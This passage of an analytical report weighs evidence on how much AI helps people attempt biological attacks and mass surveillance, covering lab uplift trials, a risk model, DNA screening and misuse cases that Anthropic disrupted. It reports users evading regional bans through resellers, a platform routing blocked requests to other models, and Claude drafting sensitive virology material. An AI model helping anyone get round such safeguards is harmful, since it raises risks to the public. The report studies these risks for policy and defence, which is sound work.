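| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The trial's designers also overestimated the success rates. They had planned for 18.8% and 40.4%, which is partly why they recruited too few people.

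The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual rates, but they were closer than the superforecasters' on how much AI would help. The virologists' medians imply that AI would raise success by only about a third, which is closer to the pooled estimate, a ratio of 1.4, than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. The virologists' main mistake may have been to overrate novices, perhaps because people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it is to learn. However, there were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues found the differences between groups rather noisy.

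After learning the results, some forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an epidemic. Most still expected AI to become more useful for lab work, but slowly. The median forecaster predicted that 7% of the AI group would finish the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

### Why AI didn't help more

One explanation is that text is a poor way to teach hands-on skills. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, the group with AI lost some faith in it, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

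Yet tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Growing cells relies heavily on it, since people normally learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group managed the task, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. It was also the task on which AI seemed to help most. Assembling DNA, the one task where the AI group did worse, begins with a problem that people can solve entirely on a computer.

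In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. Before starting the hands-on part of the DNA task, participants had to choose the right components from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having requested the correct ones. But many had requested wrong components along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

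Up to 41% of those who started the hands-on work with a workable plan completed it. If all 60 had made the right choices and then done equally well, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That is roughly a third of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Even so, bad advice from the models seems to explain a good deal of the result.

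The trial's results may soon be out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, found that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. But they tested the newer models' advice, not how people performed when using it in a laboratory, and the original trial's forecasters were wrong when they inferred one from the other.

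How participants used the AI also mattered. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could comment on photographs of cells or equipment. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users, so asking too few questions was probably not the obstacle. Better training in using AI might have helped more, and a determined attacker would have longer than eight weeks to learn.

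Other features of the trial could make a novice seem more capable than a real attacker would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials, let people attempt the tasks separately, and simplified some of them. An attacker would also face obstacles outside the laboratory. But the organisers barred both groups from email and from posting on forums, while an attacker could use a cover story to ask a human expert for help. An attacker who could do that might gain less from AI than the participants did.

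### People who already have training

Many biosecurity specialists fear trained biologists most, but the Active Site trial did not test them. Nearly all the evidence on how much AI helps trained biologists comes from exercises on paper, and AI developers ran most of those exercises.

Few developers had published human uplift trials before 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with one. OpenAI received no credit, despite its 2024 study of GPT-4. Anthropic had given groups of eight to ten contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift Anthropic found in its trials contributed to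 its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

Anthropic tested more highly trained people for the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview. It asked biologists with doctorates to write detailed plans for difficult virology work. Those with AI earned an average of 64% of the available marks, and those with only the internet earned 37%. This difference was statistically significant, unlike those in the 2024 studies, and is the best public evidence that AI helps trained biologists plan.

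Participants who used Mythos Preview made fewer critical errors than those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaging 4.3 rather than 6.6, but none of the protocols was complete, according to *Section 2*. A single critical error can make an experiment fail. *CB Threat Models*, from the same digest, describes a related exercise in which participants planned a catastrophic scenario. The expert graders found no plan that was both credible in practice and much better because of AI. The digest also lists weaknesses in the model that would matter to an expert, such as favoring complicated approaches over practical ones and having trouble telling workable plans from unworkable ones.

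AI doesn't always help trained people. In 2025, the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked other biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of a biological threat that was new to them. Those who had AI did slightly worse than those who didn't, though the difference was not statistically significant, and false information from the models misled several of them.

No public trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts with laboratory work. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology* describes the nearest thing, a project in which GPT-5 proposed improvements to a standard laboratory procedure and researchers from OpenAI and the biosecurity firm Red Queen Bio tested them. The project shows that AI can produce ideas that work in a real laboratory, but not how much better scientists do with AI than without it, which would take a comparison group.

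Peter Hall's Scientific American report, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, suggests that AI may help even professionals less with lab work than with desk work. It describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory.

### Whether experts matter more than novices

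The lack of trials with experts matters more if novices are not the main danger. Some argue that trained biologists will benefit from more capable models before novices do, because they know what to ask, recognise bad answers and can act on good ones. People with partial training may have had useful help for years by the time novices begin to succeed in trials, in which case a policy that waits for evidence of novice uplift would come too late.

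Some people who have pursued biological weapons already had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. A senior American biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

The main counterargument is that people without expertise in biology far outnumber those with it. A country of 300 million people might have 200,000 with a doctorate in biology. If one person in a million would kill on a huge scale given the ability, there would be about 300 such people in the general population, but on average only 0.2 among the biologists. A biologist's attempt would need to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as anyone else's for the two groups to be equally dangerous.

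This calculation is a good reason not to ignore novices, but it doesn't show that they are the greater danger. If nearly all of them fail in the lab, even with AI, their number hardly matters, and it isn't absurd to think that an expert is 1,500 times as likely to succeed as someone who has never held a pipette. The calculation also leaves out everyone in between. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, whereas specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. AI may therefore do most to help people with a science degree and some laboratory experience do things they otherwise couldn't. These people are far more numerous than virologists and far more capable than novices, and researchers have barely studied them.

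Trials with trained people are harder to run than trials with novices. Trained people vary more in skill, from recent graduates to virologists with twenty years' experience, so a small trial could easily end up with unequal groups. One solution is to have each participant do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare their two results. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, describes further problems in an account of the trial for METR. Teams of experts are hard to recruit, success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight because others could misuse it.

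Money is a smaller obstacle. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives as the cost of LAB-Bench, a well-known set of written biology questions. Staff time was scarcer, because the trial needed four people for more than a year.

### What a 2025 trial shows about newer models

The Active Site trial can't show how much a novice would gain from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2, which are much more capable than the models of 2025. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with models released since the middle of 2026. The original is still useful as a rough baseline for what novices can do without AI, which experts had badly misjudged. The baseline is rough because five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. The trial also shows how much can go wrong between a good benchmark score and a finished experiment.

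The available evidence on newer models comes mainly from tests without human participants. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. It asked the agents what to do next and scored each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents were good at interpreting past experiments but rarely chose the right next experiment.

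But when Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist can supply such a hint and a novice usually can't, which is another reason to expect experts to benefit first. The tasks didn't involve weapons, and a laboratory's actual decision is not always the best one, so the scores are only a rough guide to how useful an agent would be to an attacker.

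OpenAI is also trying to make its tests more like real laboratory work. In November 2026 it introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that charts and images chosen for scientific papers may be tidier than what scientists see every day, which includes failed experiments and conflicting observations. Doing well on these tasks would be more relevant to bench work than doing well on textbook questions, but it still wouldn't measure uplift.

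Developers' judgements about their newest models rest on tests with fairly few experts. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not give a well-resourced team the rare expertise it would need to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* objects that this conclusion depends mostly on exercises with human experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. So few experts can't establish that no other team would get more out of the model, though they can find serious weaknesses in it.

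That judgement also uses a much higher threshold than the Active Site trial. A model that cannot replace a world-class specialist can still greatly help a novice, or a moderately trained biologist, with known methods. Anthropic seems to take this possibility seriously. It released Claude Fable 5 for general use with additional safeguards that block high-risk biology tasks, and it gives only vetted organisations access to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as highly capable for biology research. These restrictions are evidence of the company's concern, but they don't measure how much the models help.

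Trials will probably always lag behind the models. Developers released four new frontier models during the Active Site trial, and the paper appeared six months after the trial ended. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial found substantial uplift after a model's release, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a closed model but not on an open-weight one.

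## What else would a mass-casualty biological attack need?

Even if an AI could coach a novice through every step of the laboratory work, that alone would not cause an epidemic. Someone would also have to want to kill on that scale, get the materials, work for months without attracting police attention, and release a virus that spreads from person to person. Most of the public argument about AI and bioweapons is about the laboratory work, which researchers can test, but estimates of the danger depend at least as much on how many people would try.

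### A model of the whole chain

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to put a number on every step. Luca Righetti, who also worked on the Active Site trial, wrote it for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. It covers epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years and are caused by "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who act without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the epidemic surveys, but the model leaves out accidents, states and organised groups, so the results aren't directly comparable.

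Righetti multiplies six numbers. This table shows the first four, which differ between three groups of people. An arrow shows how an estimate changes if AI becomes a good enough coach.

| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus as complex as influenza in a working laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
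| Share of those who would also manage the practical side, such as getting materials and avoiding detection | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who would seriously try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The last two numbers are the same for everyone. A released virus has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and the epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average. That chance is fairly low because nobody can reliably predict from animal studies how well a strain would spread among people, so an attacker might well choose one that dies out.

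The AI in this scenario is hypothetical. In a randomised trial, it would have to raise by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make the virus within three months. It would also have to help graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts scores at 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. Righetti assumes that nobody adds new safeguards in response.

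Six subject specialists and five superforecasters then reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals:

| | Without such an AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti: people able to carry out the work | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Righetti: chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
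| Righetti: expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers: chance of an epidemic per year | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Reviewers: expected deaths per year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, which probably pulled their own closer. Even so, some of their ranges didn't overlap. The bottom of Righetti's interval with AI is also the same as the central estimate without it, so the uncertainty about the risk without AI is about as large as AI's estimated effect.

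### Why the numbers don't seem to multiply

Multiplying the central values in Righetti's summary table gives 0.17% without AI, close to the published 0.15%. With AI, it gives 2.4%, more than twice the published figure.

The cause is a mislabelled row in the summary, which describes the third parameter as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped" and gives 67% for biologists and 33% for the others. The body of the report defines it as the share who succeed, and gives 65% and 26%. The second definition makes more sense, because a working biologist has a more believable reason to run a laboratory than a novice does. It also fits the results, since the central values give 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it when 65% and 26% are used as success rates.

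The wrong label barely changes the result without AI because two errors cancel out. It halves the number of successful biologists, who account for roughly three quarters of the risk, and multiplies the number of other successful people by about two and a half. With AI, the other two groups account for nearly four fifths of the risk, so the overcount outweighs the undercount and the total is too high.

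The death figures have a different problem, in that they seem to mix averages with medians. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750 deaths a year, not 2,000. Righetti gives a range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths per epidemic. If tolls follow a lognormal curve, the lopsided shape that Righetti uses for most of the model, half of all such epidemics kill fewer than 1 million people, and a few enormous ones raise the average to about 2.7 million. So 2.5 million looks like an average, while 2,000 and 14,000 look like medians of the simulated results, even though "expected deaths" normally means an average. On the same assumption, the averages would be about four times the published figures, or very roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 57,000 with it.

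### How a sceptic and a worrier use the same model

Righetti gives a wide range for how many people would try. For graduates, it runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million a year. Suppose a sceptic takes the bottom of the range for each group, and thinks AI will only double graduates' success in the laboratory, to 2%, and help nobody else. A worrier accepts all the laboratory gains in Righetti's AI scenario and takes the top of each range. Multiplying the central values for everything else gives these results:

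| Assumptions | Chance of an epidemic per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's central values, no AI | 0.16% | 630 years |
| AI raises intent only | 0.20% | 500 years |
| AI raises skill only | 0.68% | 150 years |
| AI raises both, as in Righetti's scenario | 1.1% | 90 years |
| Sceptic, with AI | 0.02% | 4,700 years |
| Worrier, with AI | 8.9% | 11 years |

The sceptic and the worrier differ by a factor of more than 400, although Righetti considers all their estimates of intent possible. Disagreement about intent accounts for a factor of 100, and disagreement about AI's effect on skill accounts for only about four. A perfect laboratory trial would therefore leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

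The effects of skill and intent also multiply each other. When Righetti raised only graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Raising only their intent, to one per million, left them below 33,000. Raising both pushed them above 100,000. Skill and intent may well rise together, because a three-month project with a fair chance of working is more tempting than a year-long one that will almost certainly fail. In the AI scenario, Righetti allows for this by doubling the intent of people without doctorates, but the doubling is a guess.

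### What the history of bioterrorism shows

Sceptics can point out that tens of thousands of people already have the skill and almost none have used it. No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic. Righetti cites a review of biological attacks between 1970 and 2019, most of them with anthrax, salmonella or ricin, which found nine deaths in total, five of them from the anthrax letters of 2001. A database of terrorist plots lists 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024. A researcher who went through similar cases for Righetti judged that only about two science graduates might have switched to an epidemic weapon if they could have.

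Sceptics cite Aum Shinrikyo more than any other case. The sect was worth at least half a billion dollars and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Its biological weapons failed anyway, plausibly because of contamination during production, and its attempts to spread them failed too. The sect turned to the nerve gas sarin and used it to kill 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

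Aum's failure with biological weapons is only partly reassuring. Its members worked in the early 1990s with nobody to tell them what had gone wrong, and diagnosing failed experiments is one of the tasks at which AI has improved most. The sect also shows that a rich, patient group can want mass death badly enough to try biological weapons several times.

The absence of deliberate epidemics is weak evidence too. Righetti's central values imply that, at the present level of skill, a capable attacker releases a virus about once every 126 years, so there is a 79% chance of no release in thirty years. The sceptic's numbers make that outcome almost certain. Both are roughly consistent with what happened, so we can't use history to choose between them. History does count against the worrier's estimates of intent, which imply a release every 11 years even without AI and only a 7% chance of none in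 thirty years. The true chance under those estimates is somewhat higher, because fewer people had the skill in past decades.

Public records may also miss many attempts. Newspapers and court files show about eight incidents with the poison ricin in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually try, thirty times as many. If records missed epidemic plots to the same extent, Righetti's estimate of intent from past cases would rise from 0.01 per million to 0.3, the top of the range for graduates.

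The motives of known terrorists support the sceptics' view. Most want attention for a cause rather than the largest possible number of deaths, and a contagious disease would kill supporters along with enemies. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State both directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, and neither seems to have become more interested in biological weapons after COVID-19. Lone attackers are harder to predict because they have fewer allies to protect, and followers of a few doomsday and anti-human ideologies would welcome a pandemic.

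### Knowledge, hands-on skill and patience

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest sceptical case. The thirteen researchers, including Kapoor and Bommasani, reviewed the published evidence on chatbots and biological design tools. They argued that getting information is an early step in a long chain, that nobody had shown how better access to it changes the odds of a completed attack, and that people commonly overlook the importance of tacit knowledge. They concluded that AI-enabled biological harm was a future risk rather than an immediate threat, but wrote that dismissing the possibility would be "irresponsible".

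Their evidence on chatbots is out of date because it came from models of 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are far better at troubleshooting and planning. Their argument about the chain has held up better. In the Active Site trial, the kind of study they had asked for, AI helped far less than written tests had suggested.

Specialists disagree widely about how hard the laboratory work is. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to recreate a known virus outside their own speciality. Others thought most novices could do it with online courses. The second group pointed out that many well-known accounts of tacit knowledge date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have become simpler since.

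An attacker would also need patience. From past plots and forecasts, Righetti estimates that roughly half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in a month, about a third would last three months and 8% would last a year. But the forecasters Righetti consulted expected most successful graduates to be people who persist for at least a year. So an AI that helps only the most dedicated would add little to the danger. To add more, it would have to make ordinary novices competent within three to six months, and future trials could measure whether it does.

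### Amodei's argument about ability and motive

Amodei gives the best-known reply to the sceptics in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered in January. He argues that the world has been fairly safe because few people have both the ability and the motive for such an attack. Someone who can make a plague has probably spent years in training and has a career to lose, while a disturbed loner may want to kill thousands but lacks the discipline to learn how. An AI that makes everyone as capable as a virologist would remove that protection.

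Amodei compares the process to technical support, with an AI guiding an average person through a complicated problem over weeks or months and helping when something goes wrong. This is a good answer to the objection that everything dangerous is already on the internet, because a web page can't look at a failed experiment and suggest what to change. Amodei also writes that models in mid-2025 were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The pooled results of the Active Site trial, which used models from the same period, are compatible with a doubling in the lab but not a tripling.

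Amodei and Righetti make nearly opposite assumptions about how ability relates to intent. Amodei thinks the people with the most ability may be the least inclined to use it. Righetti assumes that trained biologists are ten times as likely to try as other graduates, because they know an attack is possible and have a better chance of success. With Righetti's rates of intent held fixed, AI's effect on skill multiplies the risk by about four, but if all three groups were equally likely to try, it would multiply the risk by about nine. The biodefence researcher suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks fits Righetti's assumption better. But history could hardly have produced a counterexample, since untrained loners have never had the ability.

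Amodei thinks the best objection to this argument is about motive. Violent people often have military fantasies or particular victims in mind, so an epidemic may not appeal to them, and most may lack the patience for months of work even with AI's help. Amodei says sceptics rarely raise this objection, but specialists in terrorism had made it for years. He replies that motives change, that some terrorists have been very patient, including the hijackers of 11 September 2001, and that a motive to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once".

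That is true, but it leaves open how soon. At 1.1% a year, the chance of at least one epidemic within ten years is about 11%, and at the sceptic's 0.02% it is about 0.2%. An 11% chance would justify expensive precautions against this one danger, but a 0.2% chance might not, unless the precautions also helped against natural outbreaks. Amodei doesn't give a probability. He says only that an attack probably won't follow as soon as one becomes widely possible, and that the risk over a few years is serious.

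Both sides have commercial interests. Amodei's company sells closed models with the kind of safeguards the essay calls for, and four of the thirteen researchers behind the sceptical review worked for Cohere or Mistral, which also develop AI models.

### Planning, and the check on DNA orders

AI could also help with the practical work of an attack outside the laboratory. Most of the specialists Righetti interviewed considered this easier than the laboratory work, but lone attackers often do it badly. In one study, 76% of lone attackers leaked something about their plans. Of 48 individuals in one database who sought a biological weapon, only 10 obtained one.

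The AI in Righetti's scenario is good at planning, but Righetti leaves the model's practical success rates unchanged, reasoning that the AI's help roughly offsets the lower ability of the extra people it brings in. If that help instead raised the practical success rate from 26% to 50% for everyone without a doctorate, the annual risk would be about 2% rather than 1.1%.

Companies that make DNA to order are an important barrier, because an attacker who wants to build a virus generally needs their products. Many check what customers are buying, but Amodei noted that no US federal law required them to, and that 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order containing the genetic sequence of a historic pandemic virus. The industry disputed the test's methods. In the 2025 survey, the median expert thought that only 10% of graduates could get the necessary DNA even if checks stayed voluntary, but a large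 cluster of experts put the share far higher, and some cited unpublished tests.

An attacker has to succeed at every step, so a strong barrier at one step reduces the overall risk even if the barriers at the others are weak. If screening stopped nine out of ten attackers who would otherwise have succeeded, the risk in Righetti's AI scenario would fall from 1.1% to 0.11%, below the level without AI. This would hold for any model the attacker used, whether or not it could be downloaded. Screening may not be that effective, particularly if AI also helps people get around the checks, and it would do little to stop a state laboratory. Amodei supports compulsory screening in addition to safeguards on AI.

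### What biological design tools could add

Biological design tools can predict the shapes of proteins, design proteins that attach to a chosen target, estimate how a change in DNA affects an organism, and propose new proteins from a written request. Scientists built them to find medicines and enzymes, but a tool that can predict whether a change makes a molecule safer can often predict whether the change makes the molecule more harmful.

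Peppin and colleagues found the design tools of 2024 too unreliable to pose much danger. AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes, for example, worked less well in drug design than shapes measured in experiments. The tools learned patterns but captured little of the underlying physics or chemistry, their training data were scarce and expensive, and someone still had to make and test their designs. Scientists have since used AI to produce new viruses, which weakens the argument that the tools are unreliable. But using them still requires a skilled team with a good laboratory, which suggests that they will mostly help states and trained biologists, at least until AI agents can run them for everyone else.

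Righetti's second scenario adds an AI that can find a virus likely to spread as COVID-19 did. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because the average epidemic would kill 10 million people. The contrast was greater among the six specialist reviewers, whose median estimate of annual deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000 when AI could coach novices, and to 68,000 when it could also discover viruses. Six people are a very small panel, but their answers suggest that novices, the main focus of public debate, may not be the main danger.

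Amodei's most extreme example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Existing organisms might be unable to digest them, so in the worst case they could spread without limit. In 2024, a group of scientists concluded that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Amodei worries that an AI far more capable than those of January 2026 could shorten that time. A model based on past epidemics can't sensibly include such an event, which is a reason to treat even Righetti's upper figures as incomplete.

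### The users Anthropic caught

Until recently, the public had almost no evidence of how people with access to dangerous biology were using AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases. All the users were working scientists who got around the company's ban on use in their countries.

| The research | The user | What the safeguards stopped |
|---|---|---|
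| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread better and evade immunity | Researchers on a platform that resold access to AI; a military institute was to host the work | The first requests. The platform then sent such requests to other companies' models, and Claude later helped edit the research reports |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher with a credible institution | The use of stronger models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with weaker ones |
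| How poxviruses disable the body's defences | A reseller's customer, writing for a state-linked laboratory | Nothing. Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Molecules based on animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Very little |
| Redesigned toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Very little |

Anthropic says it is not claiming that any of these scientists intended harm. Kaelber goes too far in summarizing all five cases as attempts to enhance pathogens or toxins, since the poxvirus proposal involved weakening a virus and the venom project aimed at painkillers and other medicines. The most suspicious detail is that the toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the substances vague in progress reports, but this could have an innocent explanation, such as secrecy about unpublished work. Anthropic established that the users hid where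 they were, and it banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for that reason. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders can't check its claims.

There is also little sign that AI made the difference between success and failure. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher got limited help, mostly with data analysis, planning and writing. Getting a grant application written in an hour saves an expert a good deal of time but doesn't give them a new ability. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. When it checked 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

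The users in these cases fit the description of trained actors, and none was a lone novice. Righetti's model doesn't cover these cases, because several of the users worked in state programmes with money, staff and laboratories. The researcher's own intent may be the wrong thing to look for in such programmes. Anthropic points to the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

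Novices may still be trying. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, and a novice who openly asks for a weapon and is refused is not a notable case. The company designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons, so it blocked almost nothing in the venom and toxin projects. Anthropic now argues that no filter can distinguish a medicine from a weapon in work this technical, and that developers should offer their most capable biology models only to users whose identity and institution they have checked.

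## How large is the danger from AI surveillance?

Checking customers' identities may keep terrorists from using a biology model, but it does little against surveillance because the user is usually a government. Police forces and intelligence agencies in several countries already use AI to watch people. Experts disagree about how much AI adds to what these agencies could already do, and whether it could help turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

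### Why labour used to limit surveillance

States have long been able to collect more messages, calls and video than anyone could review. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *AI and Mass Spying* (2023) that an agency can tap a phone, but someone still has to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. Gregory Brazeal, a legal scholar whom Schneier cites in *AI and Spying* (2026), gave the high cost of human labour as one reason states couldn't watch the public more closely. During the Vietnam war, the US Army ran some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about one agent for every 67 people, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

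Computers did part of this work well before chatbots existed. Platforms such as Palantir's Gotham link records that share details like a name or phone number, but analysts first had to sort the information into categories. A language model can work directly on reports, transcripts and posts, picking out facts, guessing at a writer's politics and ranking people by how likely they are to join a protest. Much of the raw material already exists. In a court brief quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*, employees of OpenAI and Google pointed out that the United States had about 70 million surveillance cameras in 2018.

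### What it costs to read everything

According to Anthropic, an Iranian security unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets. If a person needed 15 seconds to read each tweet and note its topic and political leaning, the whole set would take about 650 hours, or four months of full-time work.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in October 2025 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. At 100 tokens read and 30 written per tweet, the job would cost about $39 with this model. Prices for the same ability have fallen since, so a current model would probably cost less.

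The second column of this table applies the same assumptions to a whole country. Mali has roughly 25 million SIM cards, and the example supposes that each one handles ten text messages a day:

| | 155,216 tweets | 250 million messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 650 hours | 1 million hours a day (130,000 people on eight-hour shifts) |
| Human cost at $20 an hour | $13,000 | $21 million a day |
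| Human cost at $3 an hour | $1,900 | $3.1 million a day |
| Cost of the model | $39 | $62,500 a day |

For the tweets, AI saves a security service a modest sum that it could have afforded anyway. Reading the messages without AI would take a workforce that no Malian government could hire, but AI can do it for about $23 million a year. Cheap reading therefore mainly increases the number of people a state can watch, and it matters most to states that could never afford a large secret police.

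Even so, the model is too expensive to run on everything. Several branches of the US military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. At the same price per record, running the model on the new records would cost $25 million a day, so an agency would still need older software to filter them first.

### How surveillance differs from bioterrorism

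A government can benefit from a surveillance system that only partly works, because finding a third of a protest's organisers may be enough to stop the protest. A bioterrorist, by contrast, has to succeed at every step of a long plan, usually in secret. A government can also run its own models. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the platform kept working because it ran on local models.

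The harm also builds up gradually, and no single event marks the point at which people have become too frightened to organise. That may be why nobody has produced an annual probability for it, as forecasters can for an epidemic, which has a date and a death toll. Many experts are still worried, and in the 2023 survey of AI authors, concern about rulers using AI to control their populations was as widespread as concern about engineered viruses.

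Much of this surveillance may be legal, even in a democracy. In 2018, the US Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location history. In June 2026, it extended the rule to shorter periods. But federal agencies hold that they don't need a warrant for data they buy. In 2020, the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up.

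### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that AI helps a government suppress dissent. It combines records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area, and areas that bought more of it had less unrest afterwards.

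MIT Economics' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* explains that repression and innovation reinforced each other because government spending on political control stimulated further advances in AI. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an authoritarian state need not choose between control and technical progress.

The cameras may not have caused the calm. IEEE Spectrum's *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* says only that purchases predict less unrest. A city that buys cameras after a riot probably also sends in more police, and unrest tends to die down after a peak anyway. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to address this. Good weather brings people onto the streets for reasons unrelated to policing, so they could test whether good weather led to less unrest where the police had more of the technology. It did, which is fairly convincing evidence of a causal effect, though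 not certain. The records of unrest also come from news reports, and a government that gets better at control may also keep more protests out of the news.

The study ends before governments had capable language models. No one appears to have done a similar study of those models, and the newer research mostly tests what they can do. In the studies Just Security describes, AI agents matched anonymous accounts to people's LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in anonymized interviews. Other studies found that models can infer someone's political views from text that never states them. Most untrained people could not do some of this work, however much time they had. An agent could give an unskilled worker the abilities of a team of trained intelligence analysts, according to MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US*.

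### Language models in security offices

The most detailed public evidence on how governments use language models is a set of cases that Anthropic disrupted between January and July 2026. These are the main ones:

| Who used Claude | What for | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service | Writing the software for a national interception platform | About 25 million SIM cards |
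| A Chinese religious affairs desk | Files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | One operator running four streams of work |
| People linked to Chinese city police and state security | Daily reports on dissent, and details of protests abroad | 10 private citizens named for "control" |
| A likely contractor for Chinese state security | Profiling and recruiting people with access to Uyghur armed units in Syria | More than 100 WhatsApp groups |
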